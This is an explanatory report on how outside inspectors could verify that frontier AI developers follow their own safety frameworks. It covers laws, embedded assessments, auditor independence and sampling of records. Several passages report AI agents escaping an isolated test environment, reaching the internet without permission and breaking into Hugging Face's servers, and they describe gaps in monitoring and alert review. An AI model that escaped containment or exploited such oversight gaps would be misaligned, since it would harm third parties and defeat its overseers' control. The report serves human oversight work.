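# Announced inspections for verifying that AI developers follow their own safety procedures

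## What is an announced inspection, and what would it check at an AI developer?

An announced inspection is an on-site visit by outside inspectors on a date the organisation knows in advance. The inspectors read records, interview staff and judge whether the organisation follows its stated procedures. The notice period is the time between telling the organisation about the inspection and arriving. In an unannounced inspection, the organisation learns the date only when the inspectors arrive.

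Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have carried out a full on-site inspection at a developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. A few outside reviewers have worked inside AI developers' offices on narrower questions, and researchers have proposed much more. The obvious thing for an inspector to check is the developer's safety framework.

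### Safety frameworks, and why outsiders cannot check them

A safety framework is a developer's published document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. It covers catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

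Much of the text in these documents is broad, but some of it is fairly plain promises about procedure. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also commits to promptly investigating any employee's report of a possible breach of the policy, and to documenting both the report and the findings. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its staff describe a model's safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews before advising the leadership on deployment.

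Outsiders can check whether Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on time, but not whether it keeps its promise about employee reports. Those reports go to a few people inside the company. Even when a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic promises only to tell its board and decides for itself whether to tell the public. Outsiders also can't see whether OpenAI's advisory group read a Safeguards Report closely or let it pass with little scrutiny.

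Homewood and colleagues describe this as a knowledge gap between the people who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including the company's own board and most of its employees. Publishing more would close only part of the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential, and that readers would need expertise to interpret them. Public documents also rarely let a reader work out the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened a bad result.

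Even an accurate published figure can mislead. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. But in July 2026, its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue that monitoring can cover one category of activity well and still leave a large gap in another.

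Outsiders learn about some lapses from the developers themselves. In an October 2024 entry on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These were small failings and Anthropic deserves some credit for listing them, but an outsider would have had little chance of noticing either.

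A company and its critics sometimes disagree about what the company promised. In February 2026, outside experts claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for a model with "high" cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that combined this capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy (Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) revisits the dispute). An inspector could have examined the internal evidence on autonomy, but would first have needed to settle what the requirement meant.

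### Compliance and adequacy

An announced inspection is one way to carry out a compliance review, which assesses whether a company does what its own safety framework says. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, if followed, would manage the risk well enough. Compliance has some legal weight, since California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each failure to follow their own frameworks (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

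Anthropic makes a similar separation in its policy. It commits to hiring a third party roughly once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It separately says it will work toward having outside experts publish comments on the reasoning in its Risk Reports, which is much closer to an adequacy review.

A company can easily pass a compliance review if its framework is undemanding, and even a careful company can fail one over something trivial. Anthropic judged that its three-day delay in testing posed minimal risk. It responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, on the ground that rushed tests were worse tests. That may well have been sensible, but a compliance reviewer would not assess the change and would only check whether Anthropic met the new interval.

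The reviewer also has to know which version of the developer's policy was in force on each day. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A reviewer covering the first half of that year would need version 2.2 for January and most of February, then four later versions in turn.

Loose wording is a harder problem. Homewood and colleagues quote an earlier Anthropic policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. A reviewer could not find a breach of this line, because "may" does not oblige the company to do anything. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies write firmer commitments, stating the conditions that oblige them to act, or that someone translate the framework into controls. A control is a specific process or technical measure that carries out a commitment and can be checked. For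 example, one control for a commitment to keep a model's safety argument accurate after release might be a quarterly review of how people could misuse the model.

Whoever translates the framework into controls decides what counts as keeping the company's promise. In the scheme that Homewood and colleagues describe, that is the company itself or a firm it hires. An inspector who accepts the list of controls without comparing it with the framework may end up checking an easier promise than the one the public read.

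### How an inspection differs from other checks

Most outside scrutiny of frontier AI so far has consisted of model evaluations, in which testers give a model questions and tasks, usually remotely and before release. The testers learn what the model can do and how it tends to behave, but not whether the company's staff follow procedures such as reviewing security alerts.

A document-only audit is closer to an announced inspection. Reviewers receive documents such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from management, and do not need to visit the developer. This is cheap and exposes few secrets, but Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers who see only such high-level documents may miss where daily practice has drifted from the rules.

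An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices, which is more access than a typical inspection involves. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluators stay continuously. In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The main aim was to test whether a technical safeguard could withstand an attack. An inspector would instead start from a written promise and check whether the staff responsible for keeping it do so.

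The work of inspectors and embedded evaluators overlaps. Charnock and colleagues, for example, also want embedded evaluators to check whether staff review alerts quickly enough, which an inspector might check too. Brundage and colleagues use the broader term "frontier AI auditing" for work that both verifies a company's claims and judges its practices against outside standards. An inspection could supply part of the evidence for such an audit.

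### An invented example: 1,200 alerts

This example uses an invented developer and invented figures. The developer uses AI agents internally, meaning AI systems that write code, launch experiments and operate company computers with little supervision. Monitoring software raises alerts about the agents and grades some alerts as serious. In its safety framework, the developer promises that a person will review every serious alert within 24 hours and record the decision. There are 1,200 serious alerts in a quarter, or about 13 a day.

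Real practice is similar. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is a company post, not framework text, and "aims" and "expects" are weaker than the wording of the invented promise. OpenAI plans to revise its framework to bring these safeguards together.

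The invented promise is only one sentence long, but its terms need interpretation. "A person" rules out a second AI model that closes alerts on its own. "Within 24 hours" requires a starting time, which could be when the agent acted or when the alert reached the queue. What counts as "serious" depends on whoever sets the grading. Charnock and colleagues note that later filters in a monitoring system can discard activity that an earlier stage flagged, so that no reviewer sees it. If a filter at the invented developer dropped 300 serious alerts, the true total would be 1,500, but an inspector who started from the official list of 1,200 couldn't tell from the list that any were missing.

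An inspector can put three questions to a promise like this.

- **Does the procedure exist on paper?** Here the inspector looks for a written instruction that names the reviewers, the deadline and the place where they record decisions. Finding it proves that somebody wrote it.
- **Was it put in place?** This takes a staffed rota, a working queue, and reviewers who have the authority to stop an agent. A walkthrough suits the question well. It means following one real case through a procedure from start to finish with the people who handle it: the inspector picks an alert, sits down with the employee who received it and asks to see each step.
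- **Does it operate every time it should?** A flawless walkthrough covers one alert out of 1,200. Suppose that staff met the deadline for 1,188 of them. That is 99 per cent, and the developer still broke its promise twelve times. If all twelve fell on the same holiday weekend, the likely explanation is that nobody was on duty, which is worse news than twelve scattered slips.

An inspector who sees only well-handled alerts may report a false pass, a finding that a procedure operates when it does not. The sample scoring sheet from Homewood and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. Its items include maintaining a protocol for escalating incidents, which the inspector marks yes or no in a column headed "Implemented". An inspector could truthfully mark "yes" without knowing how often staff follow the protocol. Homewood and colleagues also recommend interviews and walkthroughs to find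 out whether controls function as intended, so the weakness is more in the simplified sheet than in their method.

Events at OpenAI this summer illustrate the difference. The company had monitors for its models' reasoning but had not put them in place on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not see the significance of this. Staff repaired the affected service, the tests resumed, and by 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was still reviewing its own practices in late August, so it would be premature to call this a breach of a written procedure. But an inspector would not find this sort of gap by reading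 an escalation policy.

The example also shows how compliance differs from adequacy. Even if the invented developer reviews all 1,200 alerts within the required 24 hours, that might still be far too slow. In the Hugging Face incident, agents shared working credentials on 10 July and were inside the servers the next day. Reviewing the alerts, however diligently, also can't reveal bad behaviour that the monitoring software never flagged.

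A specialist adviser is a subject expert who joins an inspection team to judge technical evidence that general inspectors cannot. For example, the adviser could assess whether an alert about an agent's actions was reasonably closed as a false alarm. Self-censorship is when staff withhold or soften what they tell reviewers. An employee demonstrating the alert queue might not mention that the weekend shift closes alerts in batches without opening them.

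### The three parts of notice

Notice of an inspection has three parts, which the inspector can give or withhold separately: the date of the visit, its scope, and the particular records and people to be examined.

An inspection counts as announced if the developer knows the date in advance, regardless of what else it knows. Charnock and colleagues list several options for timing an assessment: at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after a particular event, or unannounced at the evaluator's discretion. The scope, meaning the commitments, teams and months that the inspectors will cover, can also be set in advance. The European Central Bank, for example, defines both the scope and timeline of its on-site bank inspections beforehand. Inspectors can wait until they are on site to choose which records and people to examine. Homewood and colleagues propose something similar, in which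 the company knows its full list of controls and the reviewer tests a random selection.

An inspection is announced if the developer is told in advance when it will happen, even if the inspectors don't say which records they will check. Suppose that on 1 October inspectors tell the invented developer that they will arrive on 2 November to look at alert reviews from July to September. If they also list the sixty alerts whose files they want and ask for an hour with the head of monitoring, staff have a month to work on sixty files and rehearse one interview. If the inspectors instead wait until the morning of 2 November to draw the sixty alerts at random and pick two reviewers from the weekend rota to interview, staff have the same month to prepare, but any of 1,200 files could be chosen. Even in an unannounced inspection, the developer would choose what the inspectors saw if they asked the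 head of monitoring to fetch some typical cases.

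## Who can inspect an AI developer today, and who chooses the date?

As of late November 2026, no American state required frontier AI developers to undergo outside audits, though Illinois will from 2028. Until then, outsiders can usually inspect a developer only with its agreement, and the company has a say in the dates, the questions and often the interviewees. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI since August. It can ask for information and access to models, neither of which requires a visit.

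### Illinois will require a yearly audit

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). This duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

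The audit should amount to a compliance review. A developer must implement its framework as well as publish it, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Skadden adds that the framework must describe how the developer ensures it is implemented. Cooley (2026) sees the Act as part of a wider shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work as intended.

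The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The Act has detailed requirements for the auditor's competence and for conflict-of-interest screening, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to public agencies, the auditor must also have no financial interest in the developer. That would exclude an auditor who owned shares in the developer. It can hardly cover the audit fee, since that would disqualify every paid auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract would still qualify.

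According to DLA Piper's account, the Act gives the auditor access to "all necessary materials", subject to the developer's security protocols and confidentiality requirements. At the invented developer, the alert records would count as materials. But a right to materials wouldn't cover interviewing the weekend reviewers or arriving unannounced on a Saturday, so an auditor would probably have to negotiate permission for these in the contract. A surprise visit seems unlikely, since a company that hires an auditor every year will know roughly when to expect the audit.

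The public will see a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft. The report also goes to the state's emergency management agency and to its attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### California and New York rely on disclosure

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Kodama and Chen, the law defines a large developer as a company that has begun training at least one model with 10^26 or more computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally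 every three months.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Government checking is rather limited so far, and the paper says California will need to strengthen its assessment ecosystem. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. Legislators had removed this requirement by September 2025, when *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

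Kodama and Chen's guide to SB 53 mentions no power for the state to enter a developer's offices, question its staff or visit without notice. California would more likely learn of a broken promise from an incident report or an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on risk if they report a violation to the attorney general, and a large developer must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. At the invented developer, the state might hear about the weekend shift only if somebody on or near it spoke up.

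New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires a more detailed framework than California's law does, but Kodama and Chen otherwise call the two laws quite similar. Davis Wright Tremaine confirm that neither state requires an independent audit. They add that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, which leaves regulators one fewer way to learn of a lapse.

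Two further California laws deal with auditors. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) and sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These laws may well make it easier to find a reputable auditor, but a frontier developer in California could still decide not to hire one.

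### What the European Commission can ask for

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have signed a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. Meta declined and must show compliance by other means.

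Under the Code, outsiders test models rather than inspect the developer. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving an evaluation team at least twenty business days before release, along with adequate documentation and, where security permits, a version of the model with few safeguards. The company arranges the evaluation and chooses the release date, so it largely decides when the evaluators work.

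In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission warns companies outside the Code that they may receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate models. A developer can answer a request for information by sending files, and a request for access by opening a connection to the model. A request for files could still expose a missed deadline, if the Commission knew which files to ask for. Kodama and Chen describe no office visits or staff interviews under the European rules either, but they wrote a short reference for employees of AI companies and warn that it does not replace the legal text.

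### The pledges of September 2026

On paper, the voluntary promises go beyond the laws. Anthropic's existing promise of a roughly yearly compliance review is the closest thing to an announced inspection that any developer has offered, and Anthropic would choose and pay the reviewer. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this and spoke of "employee-like access".

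On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a signatory could break its promise to the President by delaying the hiring of its auditor without breaking any law.

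Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Testing models before release would not answer most questions about a developer's daily procedures.

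### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said that this work also supported its commitments under the White House accord. The four groups have different jobs, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and ask whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
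- METR will run two assessments, one of alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and one of monitoring. Both focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

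Most of this concerns how models behave and whether technical safeguards catch them. METR's work on monitoring is closest to the invented developer's alert procedure. None of the four is there mainly to check whether OpenAI keeps the promises in its framework.

OpenAI says the assessors will see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".

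OpenAI limits Apollo's access fairly tightly. It can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Intellectual property is a broad category at a company whose main assets are code and models. Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may talk to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution about its verdict, but NPR describes similar restrictions.

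NPR found that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

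METR had published a more ambitious plan in October, under which independent evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this plan. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and called the partners credible, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's September promise. That seems right, because the published terms let evaluators speak only to approved staff and do not let them read the company's messages, and an employee would find it hard to work under those limits.

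OpenAI knows the dates of Apollo's stay, has agreed the scope and largely controls who is involved. But a four-month stay is harder to prepare for than a visit of a few days, because the assessors can presumably decide each day which of the permitted records to open, and OpenAI's staff can't keep every file prepared for the whole period.

Anthropic's part in the September pledge is harder to judge because the company has published less about the terms. NPR mentions a recent outside report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development, so evaluators are getting some access to Anthropic too.

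### Who may publish what

Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, including the questions it could not assess. Its terms, which thezvi quotes, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI may not request a removal only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to check them.

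A stricter rule applies to anything Apollo learns by talking to staff. Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose assessors worked at the invented developer under the same terms, and an employee told them that the weekend shift closes alerts in batches without opening them. The assessors could look for and publish log entries showing forty alerts closed within the same minute. If the software did not record when a person opened an alert, they would have only the employee's word. If the developer then declined to attest, readers would learn that it had declined to confirm an employee's claim. That is better than silence, but readers would struggle to tell a serious problem from a misunderstanding.

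Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. This is probably the most valuable provision Apollo obtained, because without it a reader could mistake a narrow assessment for a thorough one.

OpenAI's protocols also cover dispute resolution and "responsible disclosure periods", which usually means a delay before publication so that a company can fix a weakness. A regulator with an unredacted copy could at least check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing finding. Under Apollo's published terms, Apollo itself tells readers how much a redaction matters.

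### When the developer pays the inspector

An inspector who depends on the developer for work has a reason to go easy on it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

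This pressure can skew a report without making it false. An auditor of the invented developer could accurately report 99 per cent compliance, or could just as accurately lead with the twelve late reviews and the unstaffed weekend that caused them. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to lead with the 99 per cent figure.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the situation to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common pool that funds the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A pool would make evaluators' pay depend less on favorable reports. But Bauer-Kahan's evaluators worried about access as well as contracts, and a developer could still refuse to readmit a critic paid from the pool.

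More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September proposing other remedies. They want developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Apollo, for instance, discloses that it has worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies. Such disclosure lets readers give a favourable finding less weight, but gives them little idea how much less.

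OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually stops people from moving between the inspector and the company for a set time. This addresses the conflict of interest of an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI, but does little about that of an organisation that hopes to be invited back.

The letter also asks developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. A group would then risk embarrassment if it missed something another found. OpenAI has admitted four groups, but their subjects and levels of access differ, so they will have few chances to catch one another's mistakes.

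### California's proposals to change who appoints the auditor

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require embedded evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. The state published the recommendations in mid-November. The main proposals the governor's office listed would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification through every stage of training, development and deployment. They do not mention embedded evaluators by name, but evaluators could hardly do this work by visiting once a year, so in practice it might come quite close to embedding.

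Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, assess the companies continually and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. The organisations would get sufficient access to the models but, as with the Illinois wording on materials, that access alone would not let an inspector interview the people who watch an alert queue.

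The recommendations address the conflict of interest more directly than any existing law does. CalMatters reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or technical competence. The group also suggested that California consider having state officials assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. An assigned auditor could write the harsher version of the alert report without risking its next job.

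The companies would apparently still pay their auditors, since another recommendation would add a surcharge to those fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. Who pays the auditor probably matters less than who chooses it, because if the state picked the auditor and the company could not refuse, the company would have little to offer in return for leniency.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in the Jefferson Public Radio report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win the cooperation that deeper changes need. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent assessments done for show. A law that required only a yearly audit would leave plenty of room for a token one. Specifying what the auditor may see and whom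 the auditor may question would reduce that room.

None of this is binding yet. California's legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In Congress, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations. DLA Piper notes that developers would still hire the organisation that audits them, which would leave the choice of auditor with developers, as in Illinois.

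## How can records show whether a procedure operates?

Inspectors, whoever sends them, have to connect the commitments in the developer's framework to evidence of what staff did on particular days. They list the commitments, turn each into controls and decide what record each control should leave. Then they obtain the full list of cases, draw a random sample and trace each case in it to its source. Early mistakes are hard to repair, because even a perfectly drawn sample gives a wrong answer if it comes from the wrong list.

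### From a promise to a record

The inspector starts by copying out every commitment from the version of the framework that applied in the months under review. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes to developers' frameworks, which an inspector can guard against by keeping dated copies.

Homewood and colleagues write down an objective for each commitment before they set its controls. The objective is the concrete outcome that must hold for the company to keep the commitment. In one example, the objective is that a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough, stays accurate after release. The controls for this objective include naming two staff members to watch over the safety case and holding a meeting about it after each release.

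For the invented developer in the alert example, the objective is that a person has looked at every serious alert and recorded a decision within 24 hours. The controls might look like this:

| Control | Record it should leave | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Only two named managers can change the rule that grades alerts as serious | Change history of the rule | A change by anyone else |
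| A reviewer is on duty at all times | Rota and login records | A shift with nobody logged in |
| A timer pages a backup reviewer after 20 hours | Paging log | An alert older than 20 hours and no page |
| The reviewer writes down a decision and a reason | The closed alert | No reason, or one added after the deadline |
| The reviewer can stop an agent | Often none | The stop command fails in a trial |

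The stop command is hard to check from records because a quarter may pass without anyone using it. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for auditors of American listed companies, says that sampling generally doesn't work for controls that leave no documentary evidence. The inspector would have to ask for a trial of the command and watch it.

Under the standard, auditors also treat controls as a single procedure when the risk depends on all of them together. So if a reviewer opens an alert after two hours, within the deadline, but closes it without a written decision, the alert counts as a failure.

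### Three ways to grade

The easiest way to grade a commitment is to assess it as the framework words it. The inspector gives a pass or a fail, or adds a middle grade such as "partially compliant". Readers can easily understand the grades and compare them with the published framework, but two inspectors may well interpret the same commitment differently. Homewood and colleagues also mention grading by how confident the reviewer is that the company complies, though few reviewers do this.

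With a control framework, the inspector tests a random set of the controls under each objective and reports any deviations. Staff find a specific control easier to follow than a broad promise, and a failed control shows the company what to fix. This method takes more work because somebody has to write the controls and keep them current. A rigid list can also make it harder for the company to respond to a new danger.

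A process maturity scale measures how well established a process is, usually on five levels. Homewood and colleagues apply one to a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. A company at level 1 does little or no forecasting. At level 3, it has fully described its forecasting process, follows it consistently and uses the results in management decisions. Level 5 requires forecasts that are consistently as good as those of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The company sets a target level, often level 3, and complies with the commitment if it reaches that level.

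These methods can produce different verdicts on the same facts. Staff at the invented developer reviewed 1,188 of 1,200 serious alerts on time. An inspector who grades the promise as worded must fail the developer, because it promised to review every alert on time. An inspector with a simple control sheet might tick "yes" for the rota, the timer and the written decisions, since all three exist. On a maturity scale, the developer could plausibly reach level 3, because its staff follow a written process nearly all the time and can measure how often they miss the deadline.

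The maturity scale seems the worst fit for this kind of promise, since a company can have a mature process and still miss twelve alerts. Homewood and colleagues leave it out of all three packages they recommend. Their minimalist package grades the framework as worded, and the two more demanding ones use controls. Whichever method inspectors choose, they should report the count of 1,188 out of 1,200 next to the grade.

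### Commitments too vague to test

Some commitments are worded too loosely for any method to verify. Charnock and colleagues quote several from current frameworks. Anthropic says that outside parties will evaluate its models "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase about including external evaluations in its risk assessments. OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". A developer that used no outside evaluators all year could still claim to have kept any of these commitments.

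Promises about internal oversight can be equally vague. Microsoft says its framework is subject to its wider governance procedures, including independent internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says it is unclear whether those auditors would review AI risks and controls or only check that procedures were followed. An inspector could therefore confirm that Microsoft has internal auditors and still not know what it had promised they would do.

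In such cases, Homewood and colleagues would let a reviewer report that compliance is impossible to determine, which is much better than passing the company by default. They also suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that need a clearer definition.

An inspector should report separately how many commitments the company kept, how many it broke and how many are too vague to test. Suppose the company kept 25 of the 40 commitments in its framework and broke 3, and the other 12 are too vague to test. "No breach found in 37 of 40 commitments" would be accurate, but it would count the vague ones in the company's favour. The inspector should also quote each vague commitment and describe what the company did about it.

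Inspectors can sometimes check compliance with a vaguely worded commitment. If OpenAI released a model without an outside evaluation, somebody presumably decided that one wasn't feasible, and an inspector could ask who decided and why. A missing record might mean that nobody had considered whether an evaluation was feasible, but it wouldn't prove a breach, because OpenAI's wording doesn't require it to document the decision.

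### What four kinds of evidence can prove

Homewood and colleagues sort an inspector's possible evidence into four tiers: structural, procedural, operational and technical.

Structural evidence describes how the company intends to govern itself, and a document-only audit relies mostly on this tier. At the invented developer, a board paper might prove that the directors approved the 24-hour rule, and an organisation chart might prove that someone is in charge of alerts, but neither would show that anybody reviewed an alert. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. Equifax had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but the hackers used known vulnerabilities that it had left unpatched.

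Procedural evidence covers written instructions, system manuals, internal reports, approval emails and request tickets. An inspector can use it to judge whether a procedure could work. If the written instruction sends weekend alerts to a mailbox that nobody reads until Monday, the inspector can find the fault from the document alone. Gomez and colleagues describe such a review by METR before OpenAI released its gpt-oss-120b model. OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain the model to reach dangerous levels of capability. METR assessed the method from documentation and recommended changes, but did not test the model itself. Procedural evidence tends to miss unwritten habits. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect reviewers to read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

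Operational evidence comes from watching people do the work or hearing them describe it, through interviews, walkthroughs, meetings and everyday message threads. Gomez and colleagues argue that without this evidence, an auditor can confirm that a control is well designed but not that it works in practice. But an inspector can gather only a limited amount, and much of it depends on what staff choose to show.

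Technical evidence includes system logs, monitoring dashboards, test results and the inspector's own tests of live systems. A log can show the minute a reviewer opened an alert, so the inspector needn't rely on anyone's memory, but it can't show whether the reviewer thought about the alert. Technical evidence is the most sensitive tier because some of it would help a thief or an attacker. It also often takes specialist knowledge to interpret.

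An inspector learns most by comparing evidence from different tiers. Suppose an alert ticket lists a review at 14:05 on a Saturday, but the login records show that the reviewer first logged in at 16:30 that day. One of the two records is wrong, and an inspector who read only the ticket would have missed the discrepancy.

### How many records to read

Some checks need no sample. A short program can compare two timestamps for each of the 1,200 alerts and find the twelve reviews that missed the 24-hour deadline. Sampling is useful when a person has to do the checking, such as reading what an agent did and judging whether the reviewer was right to close the alert. At an hour per alert, one inspector working 40 hours a week would need thirty weeks to read them all.

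Suppose that reviewers mishandled a share *p* of the alerts. An alert drawn at random is sound with probability 1−*p*, so a random sample of *n* alerts contains no failures with probability of about (1−*p*)^*n*. (It is "about" because each draw slightly changes the mix of alerts that remain.)

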